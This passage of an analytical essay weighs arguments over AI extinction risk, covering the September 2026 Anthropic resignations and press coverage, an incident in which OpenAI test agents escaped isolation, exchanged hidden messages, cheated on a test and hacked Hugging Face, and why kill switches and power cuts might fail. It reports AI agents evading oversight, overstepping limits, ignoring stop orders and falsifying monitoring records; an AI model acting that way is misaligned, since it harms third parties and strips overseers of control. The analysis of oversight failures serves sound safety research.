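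The point about chips and electricity is a direct objection to the failure-to-stop claim. If people control what an AI needs, they can threaten to withhold it, and an AI that killed its suppliers could not keep running. For present systems, this is a serious obstacle to any takeover. The objection doesn't concern AI's aims or abilities, so it doesn't affect the capability claim.

But this protects people only for as long as AI needs them to run the factories and power stations, and slow adoption would extend that time. In *AI 2027* the AI waits until it has built its own factories before acting against people. People may also come to rely so heavily on an AI system that they can't cut its power without harming themselves. Pinker's point is strongest if people deliberately keep doing some essential work themselves, but companies have little reason to arrange that if machines are cheaper.

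An AI with poor judgement might not be deterred either, and could cause a catastrophe that destroyed its own power supply. An AI's dependence on people therefore protects them less from a reckless AI than from one that plans carefully for its own survival, which is the kind doomers usually describe.

### Ordinary safety engineering

Pinker argues that AI is a technology like any other and that engineers will make it safe in the usual way. *Enlightenment Now* says that people develop AI gradually, design it to meet several requirements at once, test it before use and keep adjusting it. In that view, safety is part of making something that works. His essay, according to its subtitle, explains the difference between AI safety and AI doom, and its safeguards include making companies liable for the harm they cause.

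This bears on both claims, since good design lowers the chance that a dangerous system exists, while testing and adjustment let people find and correct one that does. It also describes the past few years fairly well, as companies have repeatedly released flawed models and improved them.

The usual way of making a technology safe depends on surviving the mistakes, so Yudkowsky and Soares think it would fail for a superintelligence. It also depends on tests that show how the technology will behave in normal use, and a bridge, unlike an AI, cannot behave differently when an inspector is watching. Pinker's comparison with other technologies therefore works much better for systems that cannot recognise a test or have no reason to mislead anyone. For it to hold for more capable systems, either the instrumental argument must be wrong or engineers must have some other way to check a system's goals.

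Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If a firm worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, a court could seize the whole firm and other people would still bear 90% of the loss. After human extinction, no one could sue at all. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but a weaker one to prevent disasters whose damage would far exceed the company's value.

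The two men are closer on policy than their tone suggests. In Robbins's reading, both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, but neither wants a ban. Alexander goes further than Pinker in wanting limits on computing power, and he can imagine a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails.

Pinker warns that doomerism may be counterproductive. In *Enlightenment Now* he worried that constant predictions of doom would lead people to give up, and cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey does not show that warnings caused this attitude or that these people did any less about the world's problems. Even if Pinker is right about the effect of the warnings, the thesis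 could still be true. Widespread despair would make the failure-to-stop claim more likely to come true, because fewer people would try to prevent the catastrophe.

Alexander's own advice creates a different difficulty. He opposes "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), a proposal to ask worried employees to leave AI companies and warn the public. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes the alternative Alexander wants to keep open, in which the more careful companies race ahead of the others, use their lead to make their most powerful AI safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin, who considers Alexander one of his heroes, objects that this is in practice the same plan as that of people who simply want their own side to win. Every company that considers itself the careful one would have a reason to speed up, leaving its rivals less time to be careful.

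## The warnings of September 2026 and how they were received

On 8 September 2026, twelve days before Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate, a 27-year-old junior researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were gambling with people's lives. This is what SURA asks of worried employees. Two days later his post had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). More senior people had said similar things at least four times since 2023, as Fortune (2026) noted, but had reached far fewer readers. Forlini thinks the timing helped, because OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, and many people were already uneasy about jobs and data centres.

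### What the researchers wrote

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He expected systems that could hack anything and acquire "real power and resources".

Much of the thread was about why nobody stops. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they trust no rival to be as careful. That is a failure to hold back, but in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon also described how a failure to notice might happen. He said models can now detect when someone is testing them and are becoming harder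 to monitor.

Coxon did not think the outcome was settled. According to Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives*, he argued that the Hugging Face incident had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down, and that a temporary moratorium was worth considering.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance of this happening in the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one.

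In a follow-up post, reported in NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?*, Hubinger said today's Claude models pose a low risk. He fears superintelligence that emerges once AI starts improving itself, which he thinks is happening faster than expected. His earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most current language models "pretty well aligned".

There is no contradiction between a low risk today and a 10% risk within ten years, because the 10% is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. It is also a final figure, with everything that might prevent the catastrophe already taken into account. Hubinger's post does not break it down, but one hypothetical way to reach 10% would be

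0.5 (someone builds superintelligence by 2036) × 0.4 (it becomes dangerous) × 0.5 (people fail to stop it) = 0.1

A reader who accepted the first two numbers but put the chance of failing to stop it at 5% would get 1%.

Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave the fullest account of the three. He wrote that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise win. He said they can "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but cannot reliably align them, and that their plan, if they have one, is for each generation of AI to align the next better than people could. He added that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down".

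Coxon's claim about what "the people building AI" believe was too broad. Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA quoted by NDTV, thought such views were common at Anthropic, less so at OpenAI and fairly rare at companies such as Meta and DeepSeek.

### From the posts to the headlines

News outlets mostly quoted the posts accurately but simplified them in headlines. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* is typical. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) and NDTV also put the number at the top and reported only further down that Hubinger considered current models low-risk. Someone who saw only the headline could easily have thought that the 10% applied to the chatbot on their phone. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* clarified in its text that Coxon did not mean today's chatbots.

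Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with "chilling concerns about out-of-control AI". Much further down, it said that nobody was warning of "an imminent high-level threat", and that the fear was of self-improving AI that would be much harder to predict or control.

Commentators changed the meaning more than reporters did. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) asked whether Silicon Valley's leaders really think AI models are "likely" to kill everyone, as an Anthropic employee had warned. The employee, Hubinger, had written "could", and he put the chance of extinction a little above 10%, which means he considers survival much more likely.

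The computer scientist Cal Newport presented the warning as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He wrote that the company's staff had "declared that they have no interest in stopping", just after quoting the first point of Marks's thread. The thread's fifth point, however, is about staff who desperately want to slow down.

Some outlets did cover the question of control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Coxon was concerned about models that "could become too powerful for humans to control". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* described a trap in which everyone seems to believe the risk is real but nobody thinks they can stop alone, because stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least. In the TIME cover story *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) asked whether companies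 and governments could agree to act.

### Machines that "come alive"

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, called the public debate a "clown show". In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he said people were stirring up a fear, which he called complete nonsense, that AI systems would "come alive", realise they were being exploited and rise up to wipe out humanity.

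The technology writer Karl Bode made the same objection more angrily in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026). According to Bode, Coxon believed that software could soon gain "full human-level awareness", and Hubinger had calculated the odds that it "goes sentient" and kills everyone.

Neither man mentioned awareness in the posts that the press quoted, and the argument they rely on does not depend on it, as MIRI had pointed out. Kaplan and Bode may well be right that machines are not about to become conscious, but this answers a version of the capability claim that few proponents hold. Kaplan is more worried about AI agents than about chatbots, and wants attention on cybersecurity and product liability. He therefore accepts some of the danger but expects ordinary remedies to work. That is a view about the failure-to-stop claim, and he could defend it without mentioning consciousness.

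Newport's objection is more relevant. In a second post, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. If he is right, the danger Hubinger described cannot arise from their work. Newport thinks the real hazard is a narrow class of agents that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of most safety checks and leave running for days without supervision. He points out that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents and found no severe incidents.

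That record supports Hubinger's view of current models as well as Newport's. It is weaker evidence about future models because, as Yudkowsky and Soares argued, a system with no real chance of escaping human control has little reason to try. Newport also believes the companies could give up the dangerous agents today and lose almost no revenue. This seems optimistic, because an agent that can work unattended for days can also replace days of paid work.

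### A story or a panic

The science writer Philip Ball thinks critics should challenge how the industry frames the issue instead of arguing about probabilities. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that AI companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men who create technology no one else can understand, and that journalists therefore assume the builders know best. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton told the programme that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

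Ball is right that the interviewers should have pressed harder. Hubinger's job gives him no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a dangerous AI, for example, and his 10% estimate has to include a guess about that. But the article's subheading calls extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself", which doesn't fit the history. Ball mentions Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, who were academics, and Wiener and Good had raised the problem of control decades before there was an AI industry.

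Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, makes a mostly legal case against the alarm. He argues that AI is a set of tools with different uses in medicine, communications or defence, and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with each of them. He cites President Trump, who wrote that the existing justice system could handle anything bad "very easily", and Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and pointed out that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products.

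This is a substantive reply to the failure-to-stop claim, because prosecution after a small disaster could make companies more careful before a large one. However, the law would have to work before the harm became permanent, and a dangerous system can escape before it is released. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during internal testing, when regulators had no product on sale to inspect.

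### The marketing charge

Many critics said the warnings were advertising. Richard Seymour's article in the socialist magazine Jacobin is titled *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people took Hubinger's post as either a terrible gaffe or deliberate fear marketing. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) call doomers and AI's boosters "two sides of the same coin" because both believe powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

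Alexander distinguishes three versions of the charge: companies might be exaggerating how powerful their products are, drawing attention away from present harms, or seeking rules that would shut out smaller competitors. He replies that the leaders who give these warnings gave them before they had anything to sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, debated the risk at length with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei was already worried about an arms race in which companies neglected safety.

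Alexander also points to people who had something to lose. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, though he told Axios that he still has some in OpenAI. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the week of warnings, so if the warnings were meant to attract investors, they were not working well.

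This is strong evidence that the warnings are mostly sincere. It doesn't show that companies never exploit them, since a person can believe in a danger and also profit from talking about it. Alexander goes too far when he says that experts outside the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside. The survey figure he cites shows that many outsiders are worried but doesn't compare the two groups.

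Even if the critics are right that Hubinger would have posted the same words whether or not the danger was real, his post would be no evidence either way. A reader who put the risk at 5% before seeing it should still put it at 5% afterwards, not at zero. Sincerity does not settle the question either. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) accepts that the researchers mean what they say, but he compares their community to Scientology and sees no reason to share their beliefs. Whether a future AI would hide its goals, and whether its operators could cut it off, depends on the AI and the operators. A speaker's motives matter only when deciding how far to trust their word on these questions when there is no better evidence.

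Coxon's posts gave few specifics. Forlini complained that he offered no documents and no examples of leaders ignoring a warning sign, and did not say which projects should stop. The journalist Taylor Lorenz called it "vagueposting". Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing. He made a forecast about competition, which outsiders can judge without his testimony.

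### Present harms

Lennard's main argument is that, whatever executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. She cites data centres and AI weapons as examples, and notes that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were starting to ban AI from classrooms.

This is a serious dispute about priorities. Legislators and reporters have limited time. The victims of present harms are identifiable, and people often know how to help them, while nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Someone could fully accept the failure-to-stop claim and still think a law on AI weapons should come first.

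The usual reply is that extinction would be so much worse that even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal. In a world of 8 billion people, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average. But that calculation requires knowing that a particular law or research programme would cut the risk by that much. If the effect is a guess, a smaller benefit that is nearly certain may be the better choice. The reply is strongest where acting on both problems at once takes few resources.

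It is also unclear how much the two causes compete. Karpf, who does not believe in the extinction scenario, suggests using the warnings as another argument against building data centres. Slower construction would reduce the local harms he cares about and give safety researchers more time.

In 2023 the heads of the major AI companies signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lennard also remarks that the world's "pitiful" efforts against those two dangers are hardly a reassuring standard. This supports the people she is criticising, because if governments do so little about threats they have known about for decades, there is reason to expect them to fail with AI.

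### Critics who expect people to fail

Karpf goes much further. He writes that the AI industry has "neither the will nor the enforcement capacity" to limit the harm it does. He argues that its leaders all want to win the race and will abandon any promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient, and he dismisses voluntary slowdowns as unenforceable. He also does not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI, and he expects government to take a long time to recover the expertise it has lost. Bode claims in his article's subtitle that "our public interest regulators no longer function", which he considers much deadlier than anything software might do by itself. Bode also expects people to misuse AI agents, perhaps to develop biological weapons or disable an electricity grid.

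Coxon could have written much of this. Karpf and Bode hold the opposite view to Anna, who expected AI to become dangerous but trusted people to contain it. Suppose they put the chance of a dangerous superintelligence at 0.1% and the chance that people would fail to stop one at 90%. The risk is then 0.09%, which would justify their impatience with doomers. If they are right about institutions but the first number should be 20%, the risk is 18%. Their low estimate would depend entirely on a technical judgement, and neither of them is an AI researcher.

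Their evidence is mainly about a failure to hold back and has little bearing on whether engineers could shut down one misbehaving system. Recent events support them only in part. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a safety commitment that did not depend on what rivals did, much as Karpf would predict. But it also reports that in June the White House used national security powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. A government that can do that still has some power to stop an AI system, at least when the company running it obeys.

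### Slogans and bare percentages

The critics' misreadings had some basis in protest slogans. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, mentions the posters of the protest group Stop AI, which read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". The slogan presents a possibility as a certainty and leaves out any chance for people to intervene. It states the capability claim very plainly, and a passer-by could reasonably take it for the whole thesis.

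Wennerberg thinks safety researchers make a different mistake. Hubinger reported the possible end of humanity "as if it were a fun little factoid". Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, buried an alarming estimate in a long, heavily qualified post. He gave a chance of perhaps 20% that within a year misaligned AI would leave the reader dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting wars and disasters. Wennerberg thinks these researchers are sincere but suggests that their calm makes them hard to believe.

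Hubinger also left the most important condition, superintelligence, out of the sentence that gave the 10% figure. His first post mentions it only in the next sentence, and his remark that current models are low-risk came later. Headlines that gave the 10% figure alone were therefore fairly close to his wording.

Axios explains that within an AI company, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. To outsiders, it sounds like a safety report. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison shows why people were frightened, but most passengers would assume that someone could ground the aircraft. Hubinger's estimate makes sense only if nobody could stop the AI in some of the cases he has in mind.

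Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon resigned, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects they will "permanently lose control of it", and "if that happens then most people could die". Axios placed his quote well below the percentages in its article.

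## The Hugging Face incident and the idea of pulling the plug

Two months before Coxon resigned, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI stopped them after missing several earlier chances. The incident was a small, real test of whether people notice dangerous behaviour in time and can stop it.

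### How the incident unfolded

In July 2026 the agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do, and an internal research model that it never meant to release caused most of the trouble. Many agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and get online, then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

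OpenAI's technical report gives the main dates.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Began leaving each other messages and reached the internet | One team saw some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal software service | Investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service until it failed, then found a new way online | Repaired the service, cancelled the agents' access and resumed testing |
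| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Noticed, began stopping the tests, traced the Hugging Face attack to their own agents and announced it |
| 23–29 July | | Shut down the research model and its relatives |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data and passwords. They went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI found no effect on its own products or its customers' data.

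Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts. The company then had other AI agents reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

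The scale of the attack took even longer to establish. OpenAI invited in two staff members from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the investigators found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

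### Loss of control or a training fault?

In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) treats the incident as an early case of AI escaping human control and compares it to finding a cockroach in the kitchen, which usually means there are more. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, recounts that Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found three similar cases since April, in which Claude models had broken into outside companies. A contractor had mistakenly given those models internet access, so they had not forced their way online.

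MIT Technology Review's *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?* (2026) blames the incident on a defective model whose training had gone wrong, rather than one that was too clever. OpenAI's findings support this. The model's training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and the model rarely gave up on a task. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Most agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test, so the effort gained them nothing.

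These readings are compatible. OpenAI's oversight did not constrain its agents for nearly two weeks, which is a loss of control even though it was temporary and the agents were confused. A system that pursues the wrong thing because of its training is also what doomers mean by a misaligned system. MIT Technology Review's point counts against the capability claim, because greater ability alone did not cause the attack. It counts against the failure-to-stop claim only if companies can find and repair such faults before permanent harm occurs.

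There is some reason to think they can. OpenAI has identified the habits that led to the attack and says it is changing how it trains and tests its models. However, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, took a smaller part in the attack, so the fault was not confined to one model.

The agents' messages also bear on Pinker's argument that an intelligent machine would see what its makers do not want. One agent recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, but another then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This fits the argument from instrumental goals, though nothing suggests that the agents had a larger plan.

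### Why OpenAI noticed so late

The incident is strong evidence that a failure to notice can happen at a leading AI company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June staff traced an alert to the hacking test and found the message board again, but advised that the test could continue. When the internal service failed a week later, the leaders handling the failure did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

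Wiener's factory owner received no information until it was too late. OpenAI had the information about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the information did not reach the right people, or they did not understand what it meant. More monitoring alone would not have solved that problem.

The agents' speed made things worse. They spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours, but OpenAI didn't notice anything until more than a week after they first ran commands there. The alert that prompted its response was about an attack on OpenAI's own network. If the agents had not attacked that network, OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice, although Hugging Face's investigation would probably have led back to OpenAI.

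OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, but it had left them off to measure the models' full abilities. The late discovery therefore resulted partly from a choice that the company can reverse. Hugging Face's success also gives some support to the idea that people will be able to use AI to catch other AI. But the models most likely to be dangerous are new ones, and companies will want to test those without restrictions.

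### Why stopping the agents was fairly easy

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it was able to shut the agents down. It began stopping the tests soon after the alert on 19 July. Early the next day, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and closed 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model and related models, though it found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July.

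Finding every version of the model took ten days, even though the search covered only one company and that company wanted to stop it. Agents running on a different unreleased model also found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Engineers who stop one group of agents therefore also have to remove what it left behind, or the next group may use it.

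Still, OpenAI had an easy task compared with the one doomers worry about. It owned the model and controlled the tests. No customers relied on the research model, so shutting it down caused little disruption. The agents left tens of thousands of readable messages describing what they had done. They were trying to pass a test, and what happened to them afterwards had no particular bearing on that goal.

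A stronger system with a long-term aim might hide its messages, or wait until it could survive a shutdown. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that laboratory studies have found deception and resistance to shutdown in some AI systems. The July shutdown is therefore poor evidence that people could stop a system that was trying to resist. The late discovery in July also does not show that people would fail, because OpenAI had removed safeguards it normally uses and has since announced stronger ones.

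Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, draws a darker conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Futrelle quotes Cotra's remark that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra is describing how close the incident felt to a takeover, not estimating the probability of one. The remaining steps may well be harder, because the agents would have had to survive a determined effort to stop them and then overcome everyone else.

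Cotra's other point, that this might be the last clear warning, is more persuasive. Later groups of agents may cover their tracks better, and companies may patch over the visible problems. Carlsmith had the same worry about warning shots in general, and OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot". Barnett and colleagues could fairly cite the incident as an example of the gradual correction they expect, since a limited failure led a company to improve its methods. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the correction worked on agents far too weak to take over.

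### Could someone just unplug it?

President Trump has remarked that we "always have something to stop them". Many people feel the same about AI, and experience so far mostly supports this view. Early in 2026, an AI agent used by Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to keep such agents under control, deleted her emails in bulk and ignored her repeated orders to stop. She cut it off, which Fortune (2026) calls the digital equivalent of pulling the plug.

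For *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall (2026) asked Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, about doing this on purpose. Vermeer thinks a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial": "You literally unplug a cable." He expects local measures to be enough for incidents like those seen so far, as long as responders know where the system is running. Doing it worldwide would be almost impossible.

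Pulling the plug is easy only if the system stays in one place. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no single button can shut down the most capable systems, because they run across many computers. A company can turn off individual servers, but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### Who would have to act

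In October 2026 the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University published *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper on what would happen if the American authorities tried to cut the power to a rogue AI. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. They treat a power cut as the last of six measures because it is the most expensive and the least precise.

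| Measure | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the system and cancel its passwords | The developer or a cloud provider | It has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
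| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of its own systems |
| Make network companies cut it off | Internet carriers, exchanges and site operators | There are many connections, and missing one is enough to fail |
| Cut the electricity | A utility, a grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

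OpenAI handled the July incident with the first three measures, although its first attempt to cut off the agents' access lasted only until 8 July. It could do this because it was both the model's developer and its user.

Colgan and colleagues imagine a case in which nobody is in that position. A medium-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. Under the licence, the developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. It creates unlisted passwords for itself and sends the firm false activity records so that its monitoring shows nothing wrong.

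The story is invented, but its arrangements are ordinary. The developer understands the model, the firm controls the agent, and the data centre's operator controls the building. An operator that learns of the danger may not be sure it has the right to cut off a paying customer, and getting a court order to make it act would take time.

It might seem very unlikely that all the earlier measures would fail. If each of the first five had a 20% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance that all five failed would be

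0.2⁵ = 0.032%

Colgan and colleagues argue that the failures would not be independent, because a capable system could cause several of them at once by deceiving people or falsifying their records. Suppose that a quarter of dangerous systems are good at this, so that each measure has a 65% chance of failing against them, and only a 5% chance against the rest. The average chance of failure is still 20% for each measure, but the chance that all five fail is now

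0.25 × 0.65⁵ + 0.75 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 2.9%

That is about ninety times higher. Soares raised the same problem about Carlsmith's six steps.

People may also disagree about whether the situation is serious enough to pull the plug. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, the AI industry has no clear threshold for when losing control of a system should trigger an emergency response. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had to make this kind of decision with incomplete information, and they let the test continue.

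### Electricity law and backup generators

American electricity law mostly exists to keep the power on. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules were not designed for urgently disconnecting an industrial site from the grid, or for a danger that starts in one building and affects people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if the companies involved will not act voluntarily, and call cutting the grid connection "at best a weak backstop".

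The federal government has an emergency power over electricity, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) traces to a 1935 law. The power lets the Department of Energy order the "temporary" connection of power plants and transmission lines during a war or an emergency, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. This power to order connections does not obviously allow the department to cut off a customer.

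Officials might stretch the law and argue about it afterwards. The same article says the department used this power for a Michigan power plant that state and federal regulators had already decided customers did not need. Several courts and regulators are now considering who should pay. A government facing a dangerous AI might take a similar risk, but a utility's managers would have to decide within hours whether to obey an order that might be unlawful.

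Even a prompt and lawful order might not turn the computers off. Large data centres have their own backup power, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost grid power. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that in 2026, data centres stopped drawing 3 gigawatts from PJM, which runs a large part of the grid in the eastern United States, within seconds. That is roughly the output of three nuclear reactors.

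In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright began issuing emergency orders that let grid operators move data centres onto their own generators when electricity is short. By July nobody had used the orders, although the grid operator PJM had warned data centres to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, according to Spotlight PA (2026). The orders show that the government can get a data centre off the grid fairly quickly. But they are meant to save electricity for other customers while the computers keep running, so they would not stop an AI.

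If a site has enough generator fuel for 48 hours, an AI there can keep running for two days after a utility disconnects the site, or longer if fuel deliveries continue. The agents in July spread from one foothold to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. To stop the computers sooner, someone would have to enter the site and turn off the generators, which again requires the operator's help or legal authority over the site.

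### When a power cut would still work

The "unplug it" reply still has some merit despite these obstacles. If the system is in a known building, a willing operator can turn off both the grid supply and the generators. A company can also stop its own service without cutting the power, as OpenAI did. When the White House forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June, it went through the company, which was probably quicker than going through the electricity system would be.

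The largest AI sites are also hard to hide. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people can copy a model or smuggle chips, but a site using hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, transformers and permits. This is a good argument for watching where companies train new models. It applies less to a model that already exists because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Many smaller and less visible sites could run it.

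DW reports that Congress is considering several bills, including one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. The authorities could then shut the chips down even if generators kept the power on, and nobody would have to reach the building. But manufacturers would have to add the mechanism before an emergency, and it would not affect chips already in use.

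Owners may also be reluctant to shut a system down even when they can. Vermeer says the incentives are against it even in simple cases, since a shutdown costs money and gives rivals an advantage. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could also disrupt the daily work of organisations that depend on the system.

### The dangers outside the white paper

Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system running on machines that people can identify. They acknowledge that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move to new computers faster than people can find it and issue an order. They also set aside threats to civilisation, because officials facing one might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. They do not examine cooperation between countries or technical controls on the models.

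The paper therefore says little directly about the extinction scenario. The main problem with a superintelligence would be its ability to hide, spread or persuade people, and better electricity law would hardly matter. The legal problem is most serious at an earlier stage, when the system is still in one place but has not yet done enough harm for officials to feel justified in breaking the law. A delay at that point could let the danger grow until nobody can contain it.

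Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". The white paper's example begins in the first category. Faster legal powers could keep some incidents from becoming worse, but once recovery is impossible, the only protection left is whatever people did beforehand to limit what an AI could attack.

### Britain's rejection of a kill switch

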